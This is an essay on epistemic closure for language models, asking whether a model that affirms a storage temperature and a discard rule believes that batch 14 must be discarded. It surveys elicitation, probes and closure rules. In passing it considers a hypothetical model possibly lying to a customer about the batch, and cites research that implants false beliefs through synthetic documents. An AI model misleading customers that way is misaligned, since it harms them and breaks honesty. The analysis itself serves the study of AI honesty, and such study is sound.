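# Should a language model be said to believe what its separate beliefs jointly entail?

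## The question and the ways a model's beliefs are measured

A language model is a program that produces text, and people who work with them often describe them as believing things. *Belief attribution* means saying that a system believes a given statement, based on its answers, behaviour or internal states. This is fairly easy when the model affirms the statement outright, but harder when it affirms two statements on separate occasions and never affirms a third that plainly follows from them.

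Suppose a company uses a model to answer questions. When one employee asks about batch 14, the model answers that the warehouse stored it at 12 °C. When another asks about the rules, it answers that staff must discard any batch stored above 8 °C. Then a customer asks whether anything is wrong with batch 14, and the model replies that it knows of no reason to discard it. The model may be lying, ignorant or careless. If it is lying, it already believes that staff must discard batch 14. If it is ignorant or careless, it does not believe this, and calling it careless rather than ignorant adds only that it should.

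### Ought to believe, is committed to, believes

The temperature and the rule together *entail* that staff must discard batch 14, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if both premises are true. Entailment holds between statements, whether or not anyone has thought about them. *Closure* is the principle that whoever believes certain statements also believes what follows from them. Nobody disputes the entailment about batch 14, but people do dispute closure, and much of the confusion about it comes from treating three claims as one: that the model ought to believe the conclusion, that it is committed to the conclusion, and that it already believes the conclusion.

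The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* presents and then criticizes the simplest version of the "ought" claim, that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs logically imply. The philosopher Gilbert Harman objected that people who see what two of their beliefs imply don't have to believe it, since it may be better to give up one of the two. For example, if an inspector's report says batch 14 was in cold storage all week, perhaps the model should stop believing the 12 °C reading. Harman also pointed out that every belief has endless consequences of no interest, and that forming them all would clutter a reasoner's memory. On a more careful version of the claim, the model ought not to believe both premises without also believing the conclusion, which leaves it free to drop a premise.

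A commitment is something a believer is already bound to believe, whether or not she realises it. The idea is central to Isaac Levi's theory of belief, and Olsson (2006) illustrates it with an example in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*. A woman believes that the French city of Nancy lies south of Hamburg, then comes to believe from a map that Helsinki lies north of Hamburg. From then on she is committed to believing that Nancy lies south of Helsinki, though she may realise it only later. When she does, her performance changes to match her commitments, which stay the same. Williams gives a similar example of a murder inquiry in *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief*. Beth accepts several facts that together point to the butler, but she does not believe that he did it until Ada presents them together. Even then, Beth can stop accepting one of the facts, which removes the commitment.

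A person can also be committed to far more than they believe. Williams imagines someone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic but, because of bad testimony, denies Fermat's Last Theorem. The axioms imply the theorem, so this person's beliefs contradict one another, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. The person is therefore committed to every statement, including that the moon is made of green cheese, though it would be very strange to say that they believe it.

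So the model is committed to discarding batch 14, and there is a decent case that it ought either to draw the conclusion or to revise a premise. Whether it believed the conclusion when it answered the customer is a separate, factual question about its state at that moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) contrasts the functionalist view, on which reflecting on premises one believes *typically causes* belief in what straightforwardly follows, with Zangwill's view that someone who believes P, and believes that P implies Q, *should* believe Q. Both views allow someone to believe the premises without believing the conclusion, because a typical cause can fail to operate and people do not always believe what they should.

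### What happens inside a language model

Developers first train a model on a vast body of text. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts its internal weights until those probabilities match the way real text continues. Developers then fine-tune this text predictor to turn it into an assistant. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common method in which people rate the model's outputs for qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and further training adjusts the weights to make higher-rated outputs more likely.

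For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers at each layer. These numbers are its *activations*, the internal states that researchers can record. The model may answer at once, or it may first write out its reasoning, a *chain of thought*, which becomes part of the text it works from. In a chain of thought, the model can write the temperature of batch 14 and the 8 °C rule next to each other. If it answers at once, it can combine them only in its activations.

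### Four ways of measuring belief

The obvious way to measure a model's beliefs is *belief elicitation*, which means asking the model about a statement with nothing in the prompt that favours one answer. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses a clean version of this method. The prompt contains the evidence and the event, with no actions or payoffs. The researchers run it five times in a separate context and average the five probabilities the model gives.

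For batch 14, the model would very likely answer "yes" to neutral questions about both premises. Belief in the conclusion is harder to test, because the question can produce the belief it is meant to detect. A model with access to both facts and room to reason will probably recall the temperature and the rule, then answer that staff must discard the batch. This shows that the model could reach the conclusion in a few lines of reasoning, but not that it already believed the conclusion when the customer wrote in.

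In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written. A belief elicited after reasoning is therefore partly specific to that run of the model, and the run that dealt with the customer may not have had it.

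A second method ignores what the model writes and looks at the probabilities behind it. Hofweber and colleagues use them to define a model's *credence*, its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Take the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability the model gives to all the ways of assenting, do the same for all the ways of dissenting, and compute

$$\text{credence in } p = \frac{\text{assent}}{\text{assent} + \text{dissent}}$$

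Dividing by the total for assent and dissent excludes evasive answers. If the model gives 0.55 to assent, 0.25 to dissent and the remaining 0.20 to replies such as "I cannot comment on that", its credence is 0.55/0.80, or about 0.69. Both premises about batch 14 should score high. The score for the conclusion depends on whether the model can combine the premises without writing anything before its "yes" or "no". This method therefore tests what the model has ready better than open questioning does. It still relies on the model's disposition to answer candidly, and Hofweber and colleagues concede that it will not work for a model that has learned to lie.

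*Probes* are meant to get around that. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from a model's activations. They feed the model statements they know to be true or false, record the activations, and adjust the classifier until it separates the true ones from the false ones. A good probe should mark both premises as true. A high reading on "Staff must discard batch 14" would suggest that the model represents the conclusion as true when it processes that sentence. But the customer's conversation never contained that sentence, so researchers would also want readings taken while the model was writing its reply. A low reading could mean that the model had not combined the premises, or that the probe does not work on sentences of this kind.

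High readings can also mislead. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself without revealing what the model encodes. Two reasonable measurements of the same model can also be almost unrelated. *Not One Belief* cites Miao and Ungar's finding that the direction in a model's activations that tracks whether its answers are accurate is nearly at right angles to the direction that tracks its stated confidence.

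A model's decisions can also reveal its credences, as a person's do. On the standard account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to 75 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is open. Suppose the model runs the warehouse software and is told that releasing a batch that should be discarded costs nine times as much as discarding a sound one. An agent that minimises expected cost will discard batch 14 once its credence that the batch must be discarded passes 0.1. If the model releases the batch, it acts as though its credence were lower than that. Yet it may still act correctly on each premise alone. For example, it may enter 12 °C in the temperature log, and discard another batch when the request itself mentions 15 °C.

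Stated beliefs match revealed beliefs more closely in some models than in others. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the probabilities that models report with those implied by the point at which their decisions switch, and found a closer fit in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.5 than in Llama 4 or in Qwen 3.6 without thinking. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes a stricter check. If a stated probability is the belief behind a choice, an observer who knows the probability should learn nothing more about the facts from seeing the choice. If the choice does carry extra information, the model has used information that its stated belief left out.

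The closest case to batch 14 in this work is a maze experiment. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction, then moved that way anyway. Three cases are only an illustration, but the researchers also estimated, over 3,194 decisions, how much value the model lost by not taking the best action given the beliefs they decoded from its activations and the preferences they inferred. The average loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned first, even though the decoded beliefs had become less precise. Reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model act on the beliefs it had.

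Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measure a belief partly by whether the model draws consequences from it. They trained a model on invented documents in which cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. Then they checked whether the false temperature turned up in the model's code for a smart oven, and whether it affected the model's estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The more a claim affects such tasks, the deeper they take the belief to be. By this standard, the model's failure to warn the customer in the batch 14 case is evidence that it holds the *premises* only shallowly, which would leave less belief for closure to apply to. Depth can also vary with the task. A model they had trained to accept a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a text that stated it.

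### If "belief" is only a useful description

Some people deny that models have beliefs because models only predict text. Others accept talk of belief as a convenience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that to have a belief is to behave in patterns that an observer can capture by attributing the belief and expecting rational conduct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares beliefs on this view to the equator. It is true that the Congo lies on the equator, even though no red stripe runs through it.

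On Dennett's approach, the closure question still arises, but as a question about which attributions of belief predict what the model does. An observer who attributes only the two premises to the model will not foresee how readily it says "discard it" when asked directly, while one who also attributes the conclusion will wrongly expect it to warn the customer. The approach gives some support to closure, because an agent that acted rationally on the premises would have given the warning.

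Smolin and Wilder offer good evidence that the description is useful for capable models. They gave each model 16 prompts about each case, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred a single degree of belief from one kind of response and used it to try to predict the other. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the responses correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But each case turned on one unknown, such as whether a given player in a game of Werewolf was the werewolf. The results therefore give little evidence about whether a belief about a temperature and a belief about a rule together amount to a belief about a batch.

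A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so the reply to the customer can be a lie only if the model already believed that batch 14 had to go. Research on eliciting latent knowledge tries to extract what a model knows but does not report, and closure determines whether that knowledge includes conclusions the model never drew. Smolin and Wilder describe the MASK benchmark's honesty score as resting on the idea that models have elicitable beliefs. The reply will count for or against the model on such a score depending on whether the scorer includes the conclusion among those beliefs.

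## Closure rules from strict to weak, and what makes an inference obvious

Whether the scorer should include the conclusion about batch 14 depends on which version of closure is right. The versions differ in which consequences count as beliefs, so each can be tested on an easy inference and a hard one. The inference about batch 14 is the easy one. The hard one is to a theorem $T$ that follows from a few axioms the model affirms, but only through a proof of ten thousand simple steps, each depending on the one before. $T$ should also be absent from the model's training text, because otherwise the model could affirm it just from having read that someone proved it.

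### Six rules

Write $Bp$ for "the model believes $p$" and $\models$ for "entails".

1. *All entailment.* If the model believes every statement in a set $\Gamma$, and $\Gamma \models q$, then $Bq$. The set may be empty, so the model also believes every logical truth.
2. *One premise.* If $Bp$ and $p \models q$, then $Bq$. The model believes whatever follows from any one of its beliefs.
3. *Several premises.* If $Bp_1, \dots, Bp_n$ and $p_1, \dots, p_n \models q$, then $Bq$. The model believes whatever follows from its beliefs in combination.
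4. *Recognised entailment.* If $Bp_1, \dots, Bp_n$ and the model recognises that $p_1, \dots, p_n \models q$, then $Bq$. Entailments that the model has not noticed do not count.
5. *Obvious inference.* If $Bp_1, \dots, Bp_n$ and $p_1, \dots, p_n \vdash_1 q$, then $Bq$, where $\vdash_1$ means that $q$ follows in one obvious step. The model believes whatever lies a single easy step away.
6. *Limited depth.* Let $B_0$ be the explicit beliefs, the ones the model holds in their own right, and let $B_{k+1}$ be $B_k$ plus whatever follows from it in one simple step. The model believes everything in $B_N$, for some fixed $N$, and nothing further.

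Standard logics of belief have the all-entailment rule built in. Galema (2025), in *Explicit belief, Justification terms and Quasi-consistent evidence*, traces it to the K axiom, $B(p \to q) \to (Bp \to Bq)$, and necessitation, on which the agent believes every logical truth. Together they make the agent *logically omniscient*, meaning that it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. Under the all-entailment rule, the model believes both that staff must discard batch 14 and that $T$ is true. The several-premise rule has the same two results, and it also doesn't account for how small doubts about many premises can add up.

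The one-premise rule gives odder results. Neither the temperature nor the storage rule entails on its own that staff must discard batch 14, so under this rule the model does not believe that conclusion unless it also holds the two premises as a single belief. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* points out that even a complicated theorem of logic follows from any proposition. "If the axioms are true, then $T$ is true" is such a theorem, so the model believes it merely because it believes something about the temperature of batch 14, though checking the theorem takes ten thousand steps.

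Restricting closure to recognised entailments gives a sensible answer about $T$, because the model has not noticed that the axioms entail it. It settles little about batch 14, since nobody knows whether the model noticed anything. The rule also has counterexamples. In one from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman knows that she has ten fingers and that if she has ten, the number is not prime, but she never draws the conclusion. Bogdan (1985), in *Cognition and Epistemic Closure*, excludes such cases by also requiring the believer to accept the conclusion as a result of seeing the implication. That version is much harder to deny, but it covers only believers who have already drawn the conclusion.

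The obvious-inference rule looks like a good compromise, because the inference about batch 14 seems obvious and the proof of $T$ does not. The limited-depth rule can separate them too, once someone has chosen $N$. Suppose the model explicitly believes that 12 is more than 8. One simple step gives "the warehouse stored batch 14 above 8 °C", and another turns the general rule into a conditional about batch 14, so both results are in $B_1$. *Modus ponens*, the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", then puts the conclusion in $B_2$. So if $N$ is 2, the model believes that staff must discard batch 14, but if $N$ is 1, it does not.

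### The chaining argument

The compromise does not hold. Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, explains why in terms of knowledge, and adds that belief raises an analogous problem. For a model, the argument runs:

1. The model believes the axioms.
2. If the model believes some statements, and another follows from them in one obvious step, then the model believes that one too.
3. A chain of obvious steps leads from the axioms to every statement that follows from them.
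4. So the model believes every statement that follows from the axioms, including $T$.

A chain of modus ponens steps shows how this works. Let $p_1$ be "staff must discard batch 14", and suppose the model affirms all 999 conditionals in the company's manuals. The first, $p_1 \to p_2$, is "if staff must discard batch 14, order 30 will be short". The second, $p_2 \to p_3$, is "if order 30 is short, the northern depot will run out", and so on up to $p_{999} \to p_{1000}$. From $Bp_1$ and $B(p_1 \to p_2)$, premise 2 gives $Bp_2$. From $Bp_2$ and $B(p_2 \to p_3)$, it gives $Bp_3$. After 999 rounds, none harder than the first, it gives $Bp_{1000}$. But a model that has affirmed the manuals one sentence at a time does not seem to believe $p_{1000}$ already.

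Premise 3 is hard to attack because each of the standard rules of inference is trivial and, as Jago notes, together they are enough to derive every consequence in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "if", "all" and "some". That leaves premise 2, which is also hard to give up. Jago knows that it is warm this afternoon, and that if it is warm the washing will dry, so of course he knows that the washing will dry. He suggests that a fallible test for beliefs of this kind is whether a sincere and attentive person would assent if asked, and trivial consequences seem to pass it. Yet if nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, everybody must miss a trivial one somewhere, which Jago calls an *epistemic oversight*.

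### Why denying closure of knowledge does not help

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick famously deny closure, but the rule they reject is about knowledge, so rejecting it does not refute premise 2. In *Epistemic Closure*, Alspector-Kelly formulates the rule as saying that anyone who knows $P$, and believes $Q$ because $P$ implies it, must also know $Q$. This rule applies to someone who has already concluded $Q$, and the dispute is over whether they know it.

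In Dretske's example, a zoo visitor sees a zebra and knows that it is one. If it is a zebra, it is not a mule in disguise. But a well-disguised mule would look the same, so Dretske denies that the visitor can learn by this inference that the animal is not a disguised mule. Nozick reaches similar verdicts by requiring, roughly, that someone who knows $P$ would not have believed $P$ if $P$ were false.

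Suppose the model knows from a sensor log that the warehouse stored batch 14 at 12 °C. It follows that the warehouse did not store the batch at 5 °C while a faulty sensor recorded 12 °C. But if that fault had occurred, the log would have been the same, and the model would still have believed that there was no such fault. On Dretske's and Nozick's accounts, the model can therefore know the temperature without knowing that this fault did not occur. Dretske and Nozick can still grant that the model believes it did not occur. In the customer example, the doubt is about whether the model even believed that staff must discard batch 14.

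Bogdan connects the two questions by arguing that closure of knowledge holds only if closure of belief does, and he rejects both. His example is Sam, a mathematician who can prove that 6 + 3 = 9. A philosopher explains to him, with examples, that this is an *a priori* truth, meaning one knowable without observation. Sam accepts this, but his grasp of "a priori" is so rough that he could easily confuse it with something else. Bogdan therefore counts the new belief as different in type from Sam's belief that 6 + 3 = 9, and inferior to it. Sam's case differs from the model's because he has accepted the conclusion, and the model may not have.

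### Depth, vagueness and attention

The limited-depth rule stops the chain by always counting steps from the explicit beliefs. If $N$ is 5, the model believes $p_2$ to $p_6$, and the count does not restart at $p_6$. The obvious objection is that this cutoff is arbitrary, as any other would be, because $p_7$ follows from $p_6$ by the same kind of step as $p_6$ from $p_5$.

Depth also depends on what counts as a step. *A Reasoning System for a First-Order Logic of Limited Belief* (Schwering 2017) describes a system built for computers, in which the levels count *case splits*, the points at which a reasoner has to consider alternatives separately. Suppose the system has stored that Sally's father is rich and that he is either Frank or Fred. To conclude that Frank or Fred is rich, it has to consider each man in turn, so it believes this only at level 1. Simple modus ponens needs no case split,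 so $p_{1000}$ is already at level 0, along with the contents of the manuals, while the conclusion about Frank and Fred, which most people would reach instantly, is one level deeper.

Schwering's measure works well for its purpose. In tests on Sudoku and Minesweeper, small levels were often enough for good results. *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* (2018) also argues that levels might be better than putting a time limit on an ordinary reasoner, because they control effort in a way that people can understand. But a measure can be useful for limiting a computer's effort without accurately describing what the computer believes.

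Jago accepts that the chain has to break somewhere but denies that anyone can say where. He compares it to guests taking sweets from a box at a party. Taking 3 sweets is not greedy and taking 1,000 is, but nobody can name the number at which greed begins. He holds that if something follows trivially from what a rational agent definitely believes, then either she believes it too or it is indeterminate whether she does. This is awkward for batch 14, because if the inference is trivial and the model counts as rational, nobody could correctly assert that the model didn't believe the conclusion, even though its reply to the customer looks like evidence that it didn't.

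In *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, Bjerring and Skipper offer as a counterexample a simple artificial agent that believes just $p_1$ and the conditionals, and can apply modus ponens only once. The only trivial consequence of its beliefs is $p_2$, and it definitely does not believe $p_2$. Jago could reply that the word "just" assumes what he denies. That reply would be weak for a program that keeps its beliefs in a readable list, but a language model has no such list.

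A third option applies closure only to what the believer is attending to. In Elga and Rayo's theory, for example, "obvious" logical information becomes available in groups as attention shifts (*Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, 2021). This fits the batch 14 example. On this view, if neither the temperature nor the storage rule came up while the model was dealing with the customer, the model did not believe the conclusion then, but it would have if it had been attending to both.

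The hard theorem is more difficult to handle. Some theories divide a mind into separate clusters of belief. Jago objects that someone can write all the premises of a proof on one page and still not believe most of what follows from them. Likewise, a user can put all the axioms into one prompt without the model believing most of what follows. To stop the chain, the rule has to require attention to the conclusion as well as the premises, so that the model believes $p_3$ only once $p_3$ has come up. But it is unclear what it would mean for a model to attend to a fact. A sentence in the prompt may have no effect on the reply, and a fact that the prompt never mentions may affect the reply through the weights.

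### An impossibility result and a dynamic alternative

All these proposals aim at a believer who misses hard consequences but not obvious ones. Bjerring, in *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, proves that one standard way of modelling such a believer cannot work. In this framework a *world* is a description of how things might be, and an agent believes whatever is true in every world that it has not ruled out. If all the worlds are logically consistent, the agent is omniscient, because the conclusion of a valid argument is true in every world where the premises are. To avoid this, logicians add impossible worlds, which contain contradictions. They would like to leave out the *blatantly* impossible ones, where a reasoner could expose a contradiction in at most one step. Bjerring shows that no collection of worlds can meet three conditions at once:

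- it includes some impossible worlds;
- every world is complete, so that for any sentence it contains either the sentence or its negation;
- no world is blatantly impossible.

The warehouse chain shows why. Suppose $p_1$ and all 999 conditionals are true in a world but $p_{1000}$ is false. Because the world is complete, each of $p_2$ to $p_{999}$ is either true or false in it, so somewhere a true $p_i$ comes just before a false $p_{i+1}$. But $p_i \to p_{i+1}$ is also true, so one modus ponens step gives $p_{i+1}$, which contradicts its being false. Bjerring's proof extends this to every complete but inconsistent set of sentences. Each contains a sentence and its negation, a conditional with its antecedent and the negation of its consequent (as in the chain), or a similar inconsistency involving the negation of a conditional.

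Bjerring thinks completeness is the most promising condition to drop. A world with gaps could leave $p_2$ to $p_{999}$ open, which would hide its contradiction well. But allowing gaps does not fix the obvious-inference rule, because Bjerring and Skipper show that any world containing all the trivial consequences of its contents contains *all* their consequences, by the same chain as before.

Their own solution is to stop describing competence as a matter of what an agent already believes. They write $\langle n \rangle Bq$ for "the agent believes $q$ after some $n$ steps of reasoning", and prove that if $q$ follows from $p_1, \dots, p_k$ within $n$ steps, then

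$$Bp_1, \dots, Bp_k \models \langle n \rangle Bq$$

The steps add up, so an agent that believes $p$ after one step and $p \to q$ after two can believe $q$ after $1 + 2 + 1 = 4$, where the last step is modus ponens. In the case of batch 14, two preparatory steps and the modus ponens step make three, so the model has $\langle 3 \rangle B(\text{discard})$ but may lack $B(\text{discard})$. A direct question prompts the model to take those steps, and so can produce the belief.

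This fits the case better than any of the six rules, but it credits the model with too much in another way. The formula $\langle n \rangle Bq$ requires only that *some* chain of $n$ steps leads to $q$, and the agent may have no idea which one. A model that would never find the proof of $T$ still satisfies $\langle 10{,}000 \rangle BT$. Bjerring and Skipper also define what an agent believes after *every* possible chain of $n$ steps, but this covers only what it already believes, since it could spend those steps going over its existing beliefs. Neither notion identifies what the model will conclude from the steps it actually takes, and a customer's vague question about whether anything is wrong may not prompt the right ones.

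### What could be obvious to a model

Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave open how many steps count as trivial and which rules the agent may use, because an inference that is trivial for an experienced logician may not be trivial for a first-year student. For a language model, "obvious" could mean at least three things.

An "obvious" inference could mean one that is obvious to people. This is the natural standard for what the customer was entitled to expect, but it depends on people's abilities, and the model's may be quite different.

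An inference could count as obvious for a model if the model can derive the conclusion in one *forward pass*, a single run through its layers that produces one token. A researcher could test this by asking for an immediate "yes" or "no". Because a model has a fixed number of layers, only a limited number of steps that depend on one another can fit into a pass. This limit is less arbitrary than a philosopher's choice of $N$ because it comes from the model's design. However, a correct answer does not prove that the model derived the conclusion, since it may have memorised it.

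"Obvious" could also mean that the model can derive the conclusion within $N$ written tokens. Each new token requires another forward pass, so this comes close to Bjerring and Skipper's $\langle n \rangle B$, with tokens in place of steps. But it is also a timeout, the kind of limit that *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning* contrasts with belief levels, and a wordy model will reach it in fewer steps than a terse one. If $N$ is large, conclusions that are far from obvious will count as obvious. At ten tokens a step, a model that knew which steps to take could write out the whole proof of $T$ in 100,000 tokens.

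An inference can be obvious by one of these standards but not by another. Suppose researchers give a model hundreds of cases like batch 14. Its immediate answers are no better than guesses, but it is nearly always right after writing 30 tokens of reasoning. The inference is then obvious to people and obvious to the model within 30 tokens, but not in one forward pass. Conversely, if the temperature record is in Thai and the storage rule in Finnish, a model trained on both languages might combine them immediately, but very few people could.

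Bjerring argues that a sentence's length is no guide to whether its truth or falsity is obvious. A long series of statements joined by "and" is easy to reject if it includes both a statement and its negation. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, fits on one line, but neither it nor its negation is obvious. Judging obviousness from the sentences alone, without testing people, would therefore require some measure other than length.

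Of the three standards, the forward pass comes closest to what the model had ready when the customer wrote in, but it may not yield a neat rule. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that we can always describe systematically which information an agent can access, because some of the data may reflect lower-level facts with no simple pattern. If a model combines the temperature and the rule when a customer writes "batch 14" but not when he writes "lot 14", no rule about logical steps will predict what it believes.

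## The argument that a believer must draw obvious conclusions

It is hard to say in general which inferences are obvious to a model, but the one about batch 14 is about as simple as inferences get. If a model can't put a temperature together with a rule about temperatures, it seems odd to say that it really believes either of them. The best argument for closure develops this thought by starting from what beliefs do:

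1. A system's beliefs are the states that explain and predict what it does, given what it wants.
2. A state that never combines with the system's other beliefs explains and predicts very little.
3. Two beliefs combine only if the system draws what obviously follows from them, or acts as if it had.
4. So a system that fully believes the premises of an obvious inference believes the conclusion as well.

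The argument is attractive because a single belief rarely produces behaviour by itself. Someone who discards a batch because they believe the warehouse stored it at 12 °C must also have a belief about how warm is too warm.

### Two opposite ways to use the argument

The conclusion of the argument is a conditional, and people can draw opposite inferences from it. Someone who is sure that the model believes the temperature and the rule will infer that it also believes that staff must discard batch 14, whatever it told the customer. Someone who gives more weight to the reply to the customer will infer that the model never fully believed both the temperature and the rule.

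The choice of reading affects whether we should say the model lied. On the generous reading, the model believed that the batch had to be discarded, so it may have lied when it told the customer it knew of no reason to discard it. On the strict reading, it did not lie to the customer, but its answers to the two employees look doubtful because it affirmed something it only half believed.

Both readings have a problem with the chain of 999 conditionals in the company's manuals. The generous reading credits the model with believing the last statement in the chain, which repeats the chaining argument. On the strict reading, a model that doesn't believe the last statement must lack full belief in at least one of the thousand statements it affirmed, unless its belief somehow weakens along the chain. But it affirmed them all equally readily, so we can't tell which one it doesn't fully believe.

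### Charity

The idea that beliefs are whatever best explains behaviour owes much to philosophers who asked how anyone could work out another person's beliefs from scratch. David Lewis (1974) imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what causes what inside him, and asked how to work out his beliefs and desires from those facts. As Elliott explains in *Radical Misinterpretation*, the interpreter may not use any facts about Karl's mental life or what his words mean. Donald Davidson set a similar task, in which the interpreter starts from the sentences that a speaker accepts as true (quoted in *A New Approach to Charity*).

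Such evidence fits many sets of beliefs, so both philosophers adopted a *principle of charity*, on which the interpreter should favour beliefs that make sense of the subject. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the two versions differ. Davidson's interpreter assumes that the subject believes mostly truths, while Lewis's expects the errors that we would have made with the same evidence and training. Davidson also held that isolated "beliefs" that do not cohere with one another are not really beliefs, which is close to the second step of the argument.

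Lewis's version leaves more room for a missed conclusion. A clerk who read the temperature in one file and, a month later, the rule in another might well tell a customer that she knew of no problem. But a language model's training is so unlike anyone's education that it is hard to say which errors we would have made with the same training.

Some philosophers reject charity or limit what it supports. In *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, McGinn argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, traditional sceptical worries about the external world would not arise, a consequence he considers absurd. *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief* distinguishes a person's beliefs from her commitments, which include every sentence she would assent to if asked. She would assent to "My bed will not turn to oatmeal when I sleep", but many people would hesitate to say that she believes it. If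 charity is about commitments, it shows only that the model would agree, if asked, that staff must discard batch 14.

Definitions of belief like Dennett's, which support closure by assuming that the believer acts rationally, also have a loophole. In the version from Goldstein and Lederman that Smolin and Wilder quote, the hypothesis that a system is rational and has certain beliefs and desires only has to predict its actions "sufficiently well". The hypothesis can therefore mispredict some actions, possibly including the reply about batch 14.

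### Do models only predict text?

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that a language model might represent which statements are true because doing so improves its predictions. People likewise track the truth about many things as a by-product of evolution, which selects for reproduction. They therefore reject the objection that none of this applies to language models because all they do is predict text. In their view, the objection confuses what a system is for with how it works.

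Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model may represent the world, but point out that not every representation is a belief. A belief is defective if it is false, whereas someone who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant has made no mistake. A purely pretrained model has learned only to continue text, so there would be nothing wrong with a simple but false picture of the world that helped it do this. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the same internal states, and so turn them into beliefs. A model that answers customers has normally had some such training, so this objection does not rule out that it has beliefs about batch 14.

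### Smolin and Wilder's test

Smolin and Wilder's study of September 2026 is the most direct test of whether attributing beliefs to a model helps anyone predict it. They studied nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains. In the medical domain, the models read patient profiles from an American health survey, and the unknown was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the social domain, they read transcripts of Werewolf games. In the scientific domain, they read descriptions of survey experiments and had to judge which of two conditions would produce the higher average.

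Each domain had 500 cases. Of the 16 prompts for each case, one asked for a numerical probability, two asked for a multiple-choice judgement of how likely the event was, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, for example, one prompt instructed the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least 10 per cent, another asked whether to screen if missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless test, and the third offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Anyone who maximises expected value should switch from no to yes at 10 per cent in all three.

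The single degree of belief that Smolin and Wilder inferred for each case is a hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed that

$$\operatorname{logit} \Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z), \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. A higher $z$ therefore always makes "yes" more likely, $\beta_j$ measures how sharply, and $\alpha_j$ shifts the point at which the model switches. They also assumed that the stated probabilities average out at $z$, and that once $z$ is fixed, the responses are independent of one another. If the responses to a case had little to do with each other, no single number could predict them.

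For the most capable models, a $z$ inferred from one kind of response explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the other kind and ranked the responses accurately. The results were much worse for weaker models. Predictions for the best models also stayed accurate for ways of posing the decision, and even whole domains, that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting the formula. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to the one question about a numerical probability was over 90 per cent as predictive as all the other responses together. Weaker models' switching points changed with the wording, and these models often accepted bets only at a higher probability.

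These results strongly support the claim that beliefs predict what capable models do, but they support closure much less, because each case contains only one unknown proposition. The closest case to the batch 14 inference is the instruction to screen a patient above a stated probability, which requires the model to combine its own estimate with a rule. The best models did this well, but the rule was in the prompt, and every prompt told the model to reason before answering. The customer's message contained neither the temperature nor the rule. To test closure, researchers would have to infer separate hidden numbers for the temperature, the rule and the need to discard the batch, and check whether the first two predict the third.

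The three conversations about batch 14 were also separate. When Smolin and Wilder inferred $z$ from responses that followed one piece of reasoning and used it to predict responses that followed another, their predictions usually got worse, sometimes much worse. The predictions were still better than chance, so separate runs of a model seem to share much of what they believe. But the employees' conversations are imperfect evidence about the customer's.

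### Coherence, consistency and closure

The claim that an isolated belief predicts very little is also less convincing for a language model than for a person, because much of what a model does is answer questions. Even if a model could only repeat its belief about the temperature of batch 14 when asked, that belief would still predict its answers to thousands of differently worded questions.

Herrmann and Levinstein ask for more than this. They propose four standards for calling a representation inside a model belief-like:

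- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: it is consistent, or obeys the laws of probability, and it also covers logical combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity*: researchers can read it in the same way across different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- *Use*: the model tends to draw on it, as a believer would, in producing its output.

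A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no single standard is enough. For example, a probe may pass an accuracy test but fail on sentences containing "not".

The standard of use comes closest to the idea that beliefs must combine. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain, while researchers alter its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper, it was using the representation. Researchers could likewise alter the model's representation of batch 14's temperature while it answers the customer. If the reply stayed the same, the model was probably not using that representation in the conversation. But a representation only has to *tend* to guide the model, so failing to guide it in one conversation would not disqualify the representation.

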